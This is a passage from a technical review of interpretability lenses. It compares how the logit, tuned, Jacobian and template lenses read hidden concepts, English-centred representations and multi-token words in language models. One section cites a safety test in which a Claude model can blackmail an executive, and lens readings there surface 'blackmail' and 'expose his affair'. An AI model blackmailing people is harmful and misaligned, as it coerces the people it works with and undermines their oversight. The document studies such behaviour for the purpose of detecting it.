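Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as the planet Mars in a question whose answer is "red". They recorded how high each lens ranked this concept at a chosen position, using its best rank across layers. They also intervened on the lenses' directions inside the model and checked how well each lens predicted the next token.

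| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | second | last | first on all six sets |
| Change in output after removing the concept's direction (two-hop questions) | about half the Jacobian lens's | about half the Jacobian lens's | largest |
| Swaps that produce the expected new answer | fewer | fewer | most |
| Agreement with the model's next-token prediction | second in most layers | best | worst in most layers |

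On the Mars question, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but returned only word fragments before 58% of the depth. The tuned lens did worst on the word-association and poetry prompts, where it recovered almost nothing. On those prompts, the researchers chose positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break, and a lens trained to predict the next token tends to return that token.

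The tuned lens fails in two ways because it is trained to match the model's final output. It drifts towards predicting common words when the activation holds little information it can use, and it tends to skip ahead to the model's final answer when the activation holds a lot.

The first row of the table measures only whether a lens finds a concept that the researchers already know is there. A lens could also list many irrelevant words and score just as well, as long as the right one ranked high enough. In the removal test, a large effect on the output is partly to be expected, because the Jacobian lens's directions come from derivatives of the output. The swaps are more convincing, because they succeed only if the model gives the particular new answer that follows from the new concept.

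The Jacobian lens comes last on next-token prediction, but this is not a failure, because the lens averages over effects on all later positions, has no constant term, and is never trained on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a feature. However, predicting tokens badly doesn't make a lens better at finding concepts, so the evidence for the Jacobian lens has to come from the other three rows.

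The future positions seem to matter a great deal. The review notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens on the concept-finding tests. It gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but may well appear later, so a lens that includes later positions has a better chance of finding it.

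In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, all three lenses give mostly noise, and their top tokens almost never agree. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the Jacobian lens fails to recover it because the average derivative describes so many layers poorly. We therefore can't use the Jacobian lens to determine whether early layers really predict common words.

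### Results on GPT-2 and Qwen

An independent replication on GPT-2 found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer tested. The main test measured how high each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two lenses virtually tied at the remaining layer. In the early layers of the small model, the median rank was in the thousands for the Jacobian lens and between 1 and 43 for the logit lens. In checks of the code, replacing J with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched those from small real changes to the network.

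This comparison partly measures token frequency. The bias in GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a fixed score, and in a sample of 300,000 tokens these scores had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. Removing the bias greatly changed the median ranks at the first layer.

| | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

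Much of either lens's apparent ability to predict the next token at this layer came from favoring common tokens. Without this bias, the logit lens still had a better median rank than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, while the Jacobian lens did worse than random. The logit lens stayed ahead at all 11 layers, so the bias does not explain why it did better.

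Another variant of the experiment shows how easily token frequency can produce a false success. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it gave only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's rogue dimensions. The modified lens had become nearly constant, and it scored well because a test based on next-token ranks favors common tokens.

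The replication fitted the lens on 30 texts and later on 150, far fewer than the 1,000 that Gurnee and colleagues used, but the small sample is probably not the main problem. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on 10 texts beat both alternatives at finding concepts, and in GPT-2 the results barely changed between 30 and 150. The choice of positions to average over mattered much more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. This is still far behind the logit lens, but the improvement suggests that unusual activations at the start of a text had distorted the average. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from leaving out the first few tokens in Sonnet 4.5.

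The choice of tests limits the result more. Next-token prediction is the one comparison that the Jacobian lens also loses in Claude, so its loss in GPT-2 does not contradict the original findings. It also lost a second test, on the next five tokens of the text, which is closer to its purpose. But upcoming words are not the same as the concepts a model is using, and the replication did not test whether either lens could find a known intermediate concept. The replication also used the GPT-2 family, on which the logit lens works unusually well. It gives good evidence that the Jacobian lens is not a general upgrade, but only weak evidence about whether the lens can find intermediate concepts.

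The review describes a replication that did look for intermediate concepts, in Qwen 3.6 27B. Its lens used 25 texts, leaving out the first four tokens of each. Tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words succeeded, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed. The review suggests that the failures could be due to experimental errors or to the model being weaker. Two-hop questions gave an ambiguous result, because swapping the answers directly worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. So the lens does find some concepts in a model other than Claude, but the evidence is mixed.

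### One activation, two output steps

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes many backward passes through the model, so reusing one lens on related models saves compute. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this reuse on successive versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three later versions trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. All of the readings used a lens fitted on the base model.

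The task was addition with written working. In a line such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", Dalton read the activation at layer 23 just before the carried digit and again just before the result. Dalton multiplied each activation by J and applied the final normalisation and unembedding matrix of either the later model or the base model, then checked how high the lens ranked the number that came next. The table gives the median ranks over 30 cases.

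| Version of the model | Carry, own output step | Carry, base output step | Result, own output step | Result, base output step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After preference tuning | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Within each row, the two readings of the carry use the same activations and the same J, so the whole difference comes from the output step. A researcher who used each model's own output step would conclude that further training had almost erased the carried digit from layer 23, while one who used the base model's would conclude that it was still clearly readable there. Before the result, the choice of output step made little difference.

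Dalton prefers the base output step for comparing versions because it matches the lens and stays the same for every model. That is reasonable, but a better rank does not make a reading more faithful. Dalton's attempts to alter the carry inside the model did not reliably change the answer as expected, so a high rank here is not evidence that the model uses the digit. The 30 cases are also not a random sample, since Dalton picked steps with a large influence on the later text.

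Earlier results on reusing lenses were more encouraging. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, and kept Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. The reused lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, so it could be small even if the lens fails at a few positions, such as the one before a carried digit. Fitting a new Jacobian lens to each version of Olmo would show whether reusing a lens caused the mismatch.

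## Two disputed findings: hidden reasoning steps and thinking in English

Two well-known claims about language models began with lens readings. One is that a model works out intermediate steps it never writes down. The other is that a model trained mostly on English thinks in English even when it answers in another language. Researchers have tested both claims by changing activations as well as reading them, but the arrangement of the vocabulary can also affect the results of those changes.

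### The argument from a swap

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. They argue that it got there by first identifying the animal:

1. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens returns "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
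2. Exchanging the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations changes the answer to 6, the number of legs on an ant.
3. The exchange leaves the rest of each activation as it was.
4. So the model computes the number of legs from a representation of the animal.

The third premise is less secure than it looks. Write v_s and v_t for the lens directions of "spider" and "ant", and c_s and c_t for the amounts of each that together come closest to reproducing the activation h. Exchanging the two amounts then gives

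h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

Swapping "spider" for "ant" moves the activation along the difference between the two words' directions. This doesn't change anything perpendicular to both directions, but the directions for other concepts are rarely exactly perpendicular to them. If "spider" overlaps with "8" and "ant" overlaps with "6", the swap also removes some of "8" and adds some of "6", so the answer could change without the model computing anything from the animal.

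(The arbitrary offset in the unembedding rows does less harm here than in a raw cosine. It adds the same vector to both lens directions, so it cancels in v_t − v_s and can change only the size of the push.)

### Paris as France plus "capital"

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda develops this worry in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "capital" direction. The model could then compute the "capital" direction from "capital city" and the "France" direction from "champagne" in parallel and add them, without ever looking up the capital of a country it had identified. In their work on training frequency, Merullo, Smith and colleagues found similarly simple linear links for some common facts.

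A three-coordinate example shows what this account predicts. Let "France" be (1, 0, 0), "China" (0, 1, 0) and the "capital" direction (0, 0, 1). Adding "capital" to each country gives (1, 0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 1, 1) for "Beijing". Suppose an early activation is (3, 0, 0), which has only a "France" component.

- Swapping "France" and "China" exchanges the amounts 3 and 0, which gives (0, 3, 0).
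- Swapping "Paris" and "Beijing" exchanges the best-fitting amounts 2 and −1. The push is 3 × (−1, 1, 0), which also gives (0, 3, 0).

Swapping the countries and swapping the capitals are the same operation because "capital" cancels in the difference between the cities. If the linear account is right, one swap should therefore work as well as the other at every layer.

### What the tests exclude

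Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-hop questions, which require one fact to find another. They replaced each original concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to the activations would rarely produce that particular answer, so the swap does more than disrupt the model. But the linear account predicts the same new answers, so these rates aren't evidence against it.

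The researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers, and compared the depths at which the swaps took effect. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the two swaps being the same operation, since they would then have started to work at the same depth. It also counts against the simpler idea that the direction for an intermediate concept such as "spider" happens to contain some of the direction for the answer, "8", because swapping "8" directly should then have worked at least as early.

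This is the best evidence against the linear account, but it has two weaknesses. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, which probably favours questions where the intermediate concept matters. The lens's directions may also be worse for answers than for intermediate concepts at those depths, especially when the answers are numbers. In another of the paper's tests, the directions for number words matched the model's activations poorly, and swapping them often failed.

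Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, to check that the result didn't depend on how the lens finds its directions. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

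| What the researchers swapped | Questions with the expected new answer |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The token-aligned part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the token-aligned part clamped | 6% |

Clamping means holding the token-aligned amounts at their values from a run without a swap. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by making later layers write the new concept into the token-aligned part. But the clamp also keeps the original concept in place, which could hide a weak direct effect of the remainder.

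The table makes it unlikely that the model actually represents the concept elsewhere and that the lens directions work by accident. It doesn't settle the dispute about France and Paris, because the 25 directions can include any token in the vocabulary, so the token-aligned part of "China" may contain some "Beijing". Averaging over different questions dilutes each answer, but would preserve a general "Chineseness" that the country and its capital share.

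The linear account is harder to defend when the same swap works for several questions. Gurnee and colleagues applied one France-to-China swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. No fixed direction could link every country exactly to its continent, because if adding the same "continent" direction to "China" and to "Japan" gave exactly "Asia", "China" and "Japan" would have to be identical. A looser version, in which "China" is only partly aligned with "Asia", remains possible. Across 16 such relations, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. These prompts name the country, so they test whether different computations can use the same direction rather than whether the model computes a hidden step.

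Nanda considers the linear account unlikely for Claude, partly because other examples don't resemble a fact plus an offset. When Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night", the lens shows "fight" before the model has written the second line. Swapping it for "light" changes the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Because "morning" comes before "light", this suggests that the model chooses earlier words to suit a planned rhyme. But the two words are closely associated, so adding "light" might raise the score of "morning" without any planning. An arithmetic example avoids that problem. When Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, these quantities affected the answer at the same depths.

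The results are less clear outside Claude. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some prompts, as the linear account predicts. Over the whole set of two-hop questions, swapping the answer consistently worked better. Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. The linear account is therefore his best guess for Qwen, though he thinks it unlikely for Claude. It can't fully explain the Qwen results, because an exact linear relation would make the two swaps work equally well.

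A researcher could check this before running any swaps by measuring the cosine between "China minus France" and "Beijing minus Paris" in the lens directions at each layer. Only questions with a cosine near zero would give a clean test. Even without that measurement, there is good evidence that the larger Claude models answer many two-hop questions through the intermediate concept, but assuming the same of other models would be premature.

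### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models use English internally when processing other languages. About 90% of the models' training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word, such as a list of French words and their Chinese translations that ended with "fleur" and a gap for "花" (flower). For Chinese, they used only words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They applied the logit lens at the last position to track the probabilities of "花" and "flower" through the layers.

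In the largest model, the first 40 of the 80 layers gave an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary. "Flower" dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and "花" in the last ten layers. German, French and Russian showed the same intermediate English stage. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it would have learned to turn an English-looking vector into "花".

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages. This is a more careful conclusion than the common summary of their result, "the model thinks in English". In the middle layers, the vectors were only about a fifth as closely aligned with the unembedding rows as the rows are with each other, so most of each vector was irrelevant to the immediate choice of a word.

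Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose content words in English and then translate them. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the logit lens showed the English equivalent of each word. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions and articles rarely did. A general preference for common English tokens would have favoured "the" and "of", so it can't explain this pattern by itself. But function words have less definite translations, which makes their English equivalents harder to count.

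### How the vocabulary could produce English

A vector that represents only a concept, with no language, could give the same readings. Nanda points out that the tokens for a word and its translation probably have similar unembedding rows that differ mainly by a language direction. The vector would then give both tokens high scores, and a small constant advantage, such as a longer row, would decide which ranked first.

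Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept of a flower and the second represents Chinese as opposed to English. Let the row for "flower" be (1.15, −0.3) and the row for "花" be (1, 0.3), so the English row is about 14% longer. The table shows the scores, and the probabilities if these are the only two tokens.

| Vector | "flower" | "花" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: concept only, (20, 0) | 23 (95%) | 20 (5%) |
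| Late layer: concept plus Chinese, (20, 10) | 20 (5%) | 23 (95%) |

The reading switches from English to Chinese, although the vector never contained anything English. The difference in length is realistic, since Wendler and colleagues measured an average row length of 1.52 in Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 0.23, or 15% of the average. They describe the rows as lying approximately on a sphere, which is reasonable for a sketch of the geometry, but a 15% spread is enough to reverse a close ranking. They don't report whether the English rows were longer.

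Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, compared row lengths between groups of languages in newer models to investigate why models sometimes insert a word from the wrong language. The table gives the share of each group's tokens whose rows are among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. If length were unrelated to language, every figure would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
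|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |

Well-resourced languages tend to have more very long rows, but in Qwen3-8B row length would favour Chinese rather than English. Zhang and colleagues say that length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have long rows. Their Latin group also combines English with French and German, so data for that group can't explain why Llama 2 would prefer "flower" to "fleur". They also measured the raw rows, whose lengths depend partly on the arbitrary offset. Dividing by length removes one constant advantage but leaves the offset in place. A better check of the Llama 2 result would be to centre the rows, scale them to equal length and see whether English still came first.

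Row length can't account for everything, because Wendler and colleagues got different results from the same 139 Chinese words in two tasks. When the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, English clearly came first. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. The rows were identical in both tasks, so the difference must come from the activations.

They suggest that tokenisation might explain why the repetition results differed for Chinese. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, and the model may take less of a detour through English when a word has its own token. Estonian makes this doubtful, because its repetition results were much like those for Chinese even though only one of its 99 words was a single token.

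### Changing an English direction in a Chinese answer

Interventions can show whether the model uses the directions that the lens labels as English. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), and it answered "大" (big). The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "长" (long). If the English words had appeared only because of the lens, the swap should not have produced this answer.

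But the swap can't tell English from a shared concept, for the same reason that a swap of France and China can fail to test a two-hop question. If "大" is "big" plus a Chinese direction, and "长" is "long" plus the same direction, then

v_长 − v_大 = v_long − v_big

The language cancels, so swapping the English words would be the same operation as swapping the Chinese words. Nanda's Qwen replication made the useful comparison, testing whether the English swap works better than the Chinese one, with the Chinese tokens as a baseline. He counts its multilingual test as a success for both reading and swapping. The result is more convincing if row lengths in Qwen 3.6 resemble those in Qwen3, because they should then have favoured Chinese. He concludes that English is probably the default in Claude, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

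Schut and colleagues compared languages more directly by adding vectors to a model's activations to make it write about a chosen topic, such as animals. They derived these vectors from sentences in different languages. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. This fits an English-centred representation, but the models are also best at English, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a concept shared across languages.

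In a separate test, they mixed the activations for the same question about a capital city asked in two languages. The model usually still named the right city but tended to answer in English. A constant advantage for English tokens could also produce that preference when the two languages are mixed in similar amounts.

### Evidence for shared concepts

Some experiments measure only the model's final output, which avoids the problem of reading middle layers through the vocabulary. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One run of Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German into Italian, and the other translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the last position's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

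| Layer of the copied vector | Output of the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying a vector from layers 12–16 changed the output language but not the concept. The model had therefore determined the output language at that position before the concept was represented there.

To change the concept and keep the language, Dumas and colleagues patched the position of the word to be translated. They also replaced its vectors with an average over prompts in which the same concept appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than one taken from a single prompt. If each language had its own incompatible version of the concept, the average should have been incoherent. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such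 improvement, so the gain doesn't come from averaging alone. They found the same benefit in six other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) adds that interventions in one language or data type predictably change outputs in another.

This is strong evidence that models use concepts shared between languages, but it doesn't show that the shared representation is language-neutral. If the model converted every language to English internally, averaging five languages would preserve the English version, and the experiment would give the same result.

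Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tried to separate language from content by patching whole-sentence translations. They copied vectors from translations that a model did well into translations of the same sentence that it did badly. As a control, they copied vectors from a different sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, vectors from translations into English switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16. At layer 16, vectors from the same sentence and from a different sentence both raised the translation score by 28.5 points, so the vectors carried the language but no measurable content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and most switches to a specific non-English language began between layers 22 and 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths.

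Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as an English default. If they are right, the signal can't mean that the model has already formed the content in English, because the content isn't at this position yet. But the copied vectors came from runs whose prompts asked for English, so they may have carried that request rather than a default that is also present when the prompt asks for Khmer. The Llama 2 experiment also moved Italian before the concept, which suggests that an early language signal isn't always specific to English. Because Qian and Scherrer changed only the last position, their results don't show how the model represents the content at earlier positions.

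### Models trained on other languages

If English dominates the readings because it dominates the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should give different readings. The four models that Schut and colleagues studied partly fit this prediction. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English inside the network was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages and which has the most multilingual training of the four. But Mixtral and Llama 3.1 also differed for French and German, which are well represented in both models' training text, so the mix can't explain every difference. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but four models are too few to separate these explanations.

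Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama 3.1-8B and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama 2 model further trained on Chinese. They applied a logit lens to each model during translation. In an example from English into Chinese, English dominated Llama 3.1 until the final layers, while Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2. Aya-23 also showed Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language, but English was still strongest.

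The change from English to Chinese is what we would expect if the main training language shaped the shared representation. But the source word was English and the target was Chinese, so English in the middle layers could be a trace of the input, and Chinese could be an early version of the answer. A translation from French to Russian would avoid this problem. Chinese-LLaMA-2 also adds about 20,000 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary, so the two models differ in both their training text and the words the lens can return. Training the same model on two language mixes with one fixed vocabulary would isolate the effect of the training text.

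The size of each language's vocabulary matters most when researchers count tokens by language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of models' written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 moved towards English in earlier layers than two other models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. The paper calls this evidence suggestive rather than causal, and it could only separate English from everything else because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Zhang and colleagues found that 62% of the tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary use Latin script and 18% are Chinese or Japanese. Tokens picked at random from that vocabulary would therefore be in Latin script more than three times as often as in Chinese or Japanese, and a comparison between models has to subtract this baseline for each vocabulary.

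## Concepts that have no token of their own

Every lens described so far scores tokens, so it can only identify concepts that have a token of their own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from a safety test in which a Claude model has the chance to blackmail an executive. The Jacobian lens ranked "black" and "ext" near the top of its list, because "blackmail" takes more than one token and "ext" is probably the start of "extort". When a question required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest token the lens returned was "phot".

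"Phot" leaves little doubt about the full word, but "black" could begin "blackmail", "blackberry" or "black hole". Someone who has read the transcript will pick "blackmail", perhaps without noticing that they supplied the rest of the word themselves.

Whether a concept has its own token depends on the text used to build the tokeniser and on how the word is spelled. In Llama 2, "Hawaii" is two tokens and "hawaii" is four. The tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so a lens could return any of these pieces and a reader would see no hint of north or east.

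### How models put words back together

Two studies from 2024 found evidence that models build representations of whole words from the tokens those words are split into. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht et al. (2024) trained linear classifiers to recover the current and preceding tokens from hidden vectors in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the early layers, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply only at the last token of a split word or of a name such as "Star Wars". Feucht et al. suggest that the model overwrites the fragments with a single item from an "implicit vocabulary". Their attempt to list that vocabulary found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text, so the drop in accuracy is a poor way to detect individual words.

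Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea more directly. They split words that have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the vector at the last fragment matched the original word's input embedding better than any other token's in more than 80% of cases. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so for these they inserted the last fragment's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to write out the whole word.

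The word "erasure" seems too strong. If one vector is enough for the model to spell out every fragment, the information about the fragments is still there in some form, even if a linear classifier can't recover it.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how twelve models assemble a word from its pieces. They compared the late-layer vector of an artificially split word with that of the intact word. Only some of the splits worked. Given "advanced" split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted continuations such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

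They then copied activations from words that worked into words that failed, using pairs that share a fragment. Some pairs shared their last fragment, such as "poor" ("po" + "or"), which worked, and "error" ("err" + "or"), which failed. For these pairs, copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's representation. For pairs that shared their first fragment, copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

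Because this evidence comes from interventions, it supports computation in use rather than inheritance. But the method requires an intact version of each word for comparison, so it can't be applied to rare words and names that always take several tokens, and those are the ones a lens can't name. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble prefixes step by step before they reach the full word, and one prefix can belong to several words. A fragment in an early reading may therefore be all the model has assembled so far.

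### The template lens

For many split words, then, there is a representation to find, but the unembedding matrix has no row for it. Gurnee and colleagues built a replacement for the missing rows, the template lens, for a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. They centred and whitened the result to get a direction for word w at each layer:

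t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation before w, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and that before "blackmail" these coordinates average 5 and 1 above their overall means. If we ignore λ, the template is (0.05, 1). The first coordinate differs more, but by only half a standard deviation, so the template gives it little weight.

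A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, connects these templates to the Jacobian lens. If activations x follow a normal distribution and g(x) is the probability that the model says w next, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average derivative, the kind of quantity the Jacobian lens measures. The right side weights activations by the probability of w, which picks out those that come before w, so the average is proportional to μ_w − μ. The template therefore points in the same direction as the average derivative. Gurnee and colleagues caution that real activations aren't normally distributed and that the next word depends on more than one activation. The templates also concern only the next word, whereas the Jacobian lens includes effects on all later positions.

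The template lens worked well on split words, and found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in the two examples above. Across 126 prompts with hidden intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse on concepts with more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The templates also worked better for swapping concepts. Claude gave "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't.

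Like the tuned lens, the template lens fits a linear predictor of what the model will say, and it has some of the same faults. In early layers, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. At the final layer, even when the model's next word was on the lens's word list, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they were irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the list, but that doesn't correct for words that get a smaller undeserved boost. The lens also replaces one fixed vocabulary with another, so a concept outside its 12,700 words still can't appear.

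Another method, the "oracle lens", trains additional models to propose free-form phrases whose templates together reconstruct an activation. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "expose his affair and". Its directions are modelled on the templates, so it probably shares some of their faults, and it requires much more compute.

### Letting the model suggest the concept

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list with a method they call Concept Lens. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. Concept Lens continues from there:

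1. It gives the model the prompt and the fragment "black", and collects likely completions, such as "black hole".
2. It asks the model to remember each candidate, then has it read "The capital of France is Paris." It averages the activations over this unrelated sentence and subtracts their usual values, which leaves a direction for the candidate.
3. It ranks the candidates together with ordinary tokens by how closely their directions match the original activation. All directions have the same length at this stage, so long unembedding rows get no advantage.

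The researchers tested it on 2,400 questions with a hidden multi-token concept, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used the Jacobian lens and the R-lens, a newer variant intended to read early layers better. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten when researchers supplied the concept |
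|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 44% | 37% | 89% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 62% | 54% | 90% |
| Template lens (38,400 concepts) | 26% | 22% | 74% |

All three methods usually recognise the right concept if it is on their list, so the main difficulty is getting it onto the list. This is a problem for Concept Lens because its candidates come partly from the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, a result that reflects the prompt as much as the activation. The ranking does depend on the activation. When Gong and colleagues swapped the activations of paired questions and kept the candidates fixed, the ranking changed to match. But every test question describes its hidden concept indirectly. A plan that nobody could guess from the prompt would be a harder case, and probably a more important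 one for safety.

Swapping the concepts' directions moved the new answer into the model's top ten and the old answer out of it in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with about 1% for random directions. This is a looser standard than requiring the new answer to come first. The test also doesn't rule out the worry about France and Paris from the previous section, since the direction for "black hole" might contain some of the direction for "event horizon". Template swaps succeeded in only 1% to 10% of trials, although in Claude they had worked about as well as Jacobian swaps on single-token concepts. The difference could come from the models or from how Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens.

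### One sum, two tokenisers

The effect of tokenisation is especially clear with numbers, because models split the same number differently. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 can treat 578 as one token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split it into 5, 7 and 8. After "347 + 231 =", a lens on a model of the first type may show "578" all at once, which looks like recalling a fact. On a model of the second type, it shows "5" first and the remaining digits only at later positions, which looks like a staged calculation.

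The split can also hide steps. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn. With a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits, the leading tokens would be "2", "4" and "4", so the step from 42 to 49 would not change the leading token.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found that the two kinds of model do different things. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and independently varied how the models read numbers and how they wrote them. Then they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to find each digit of the answer in the activations at the equals sign. The accuracies are for the checkpoints they probed.

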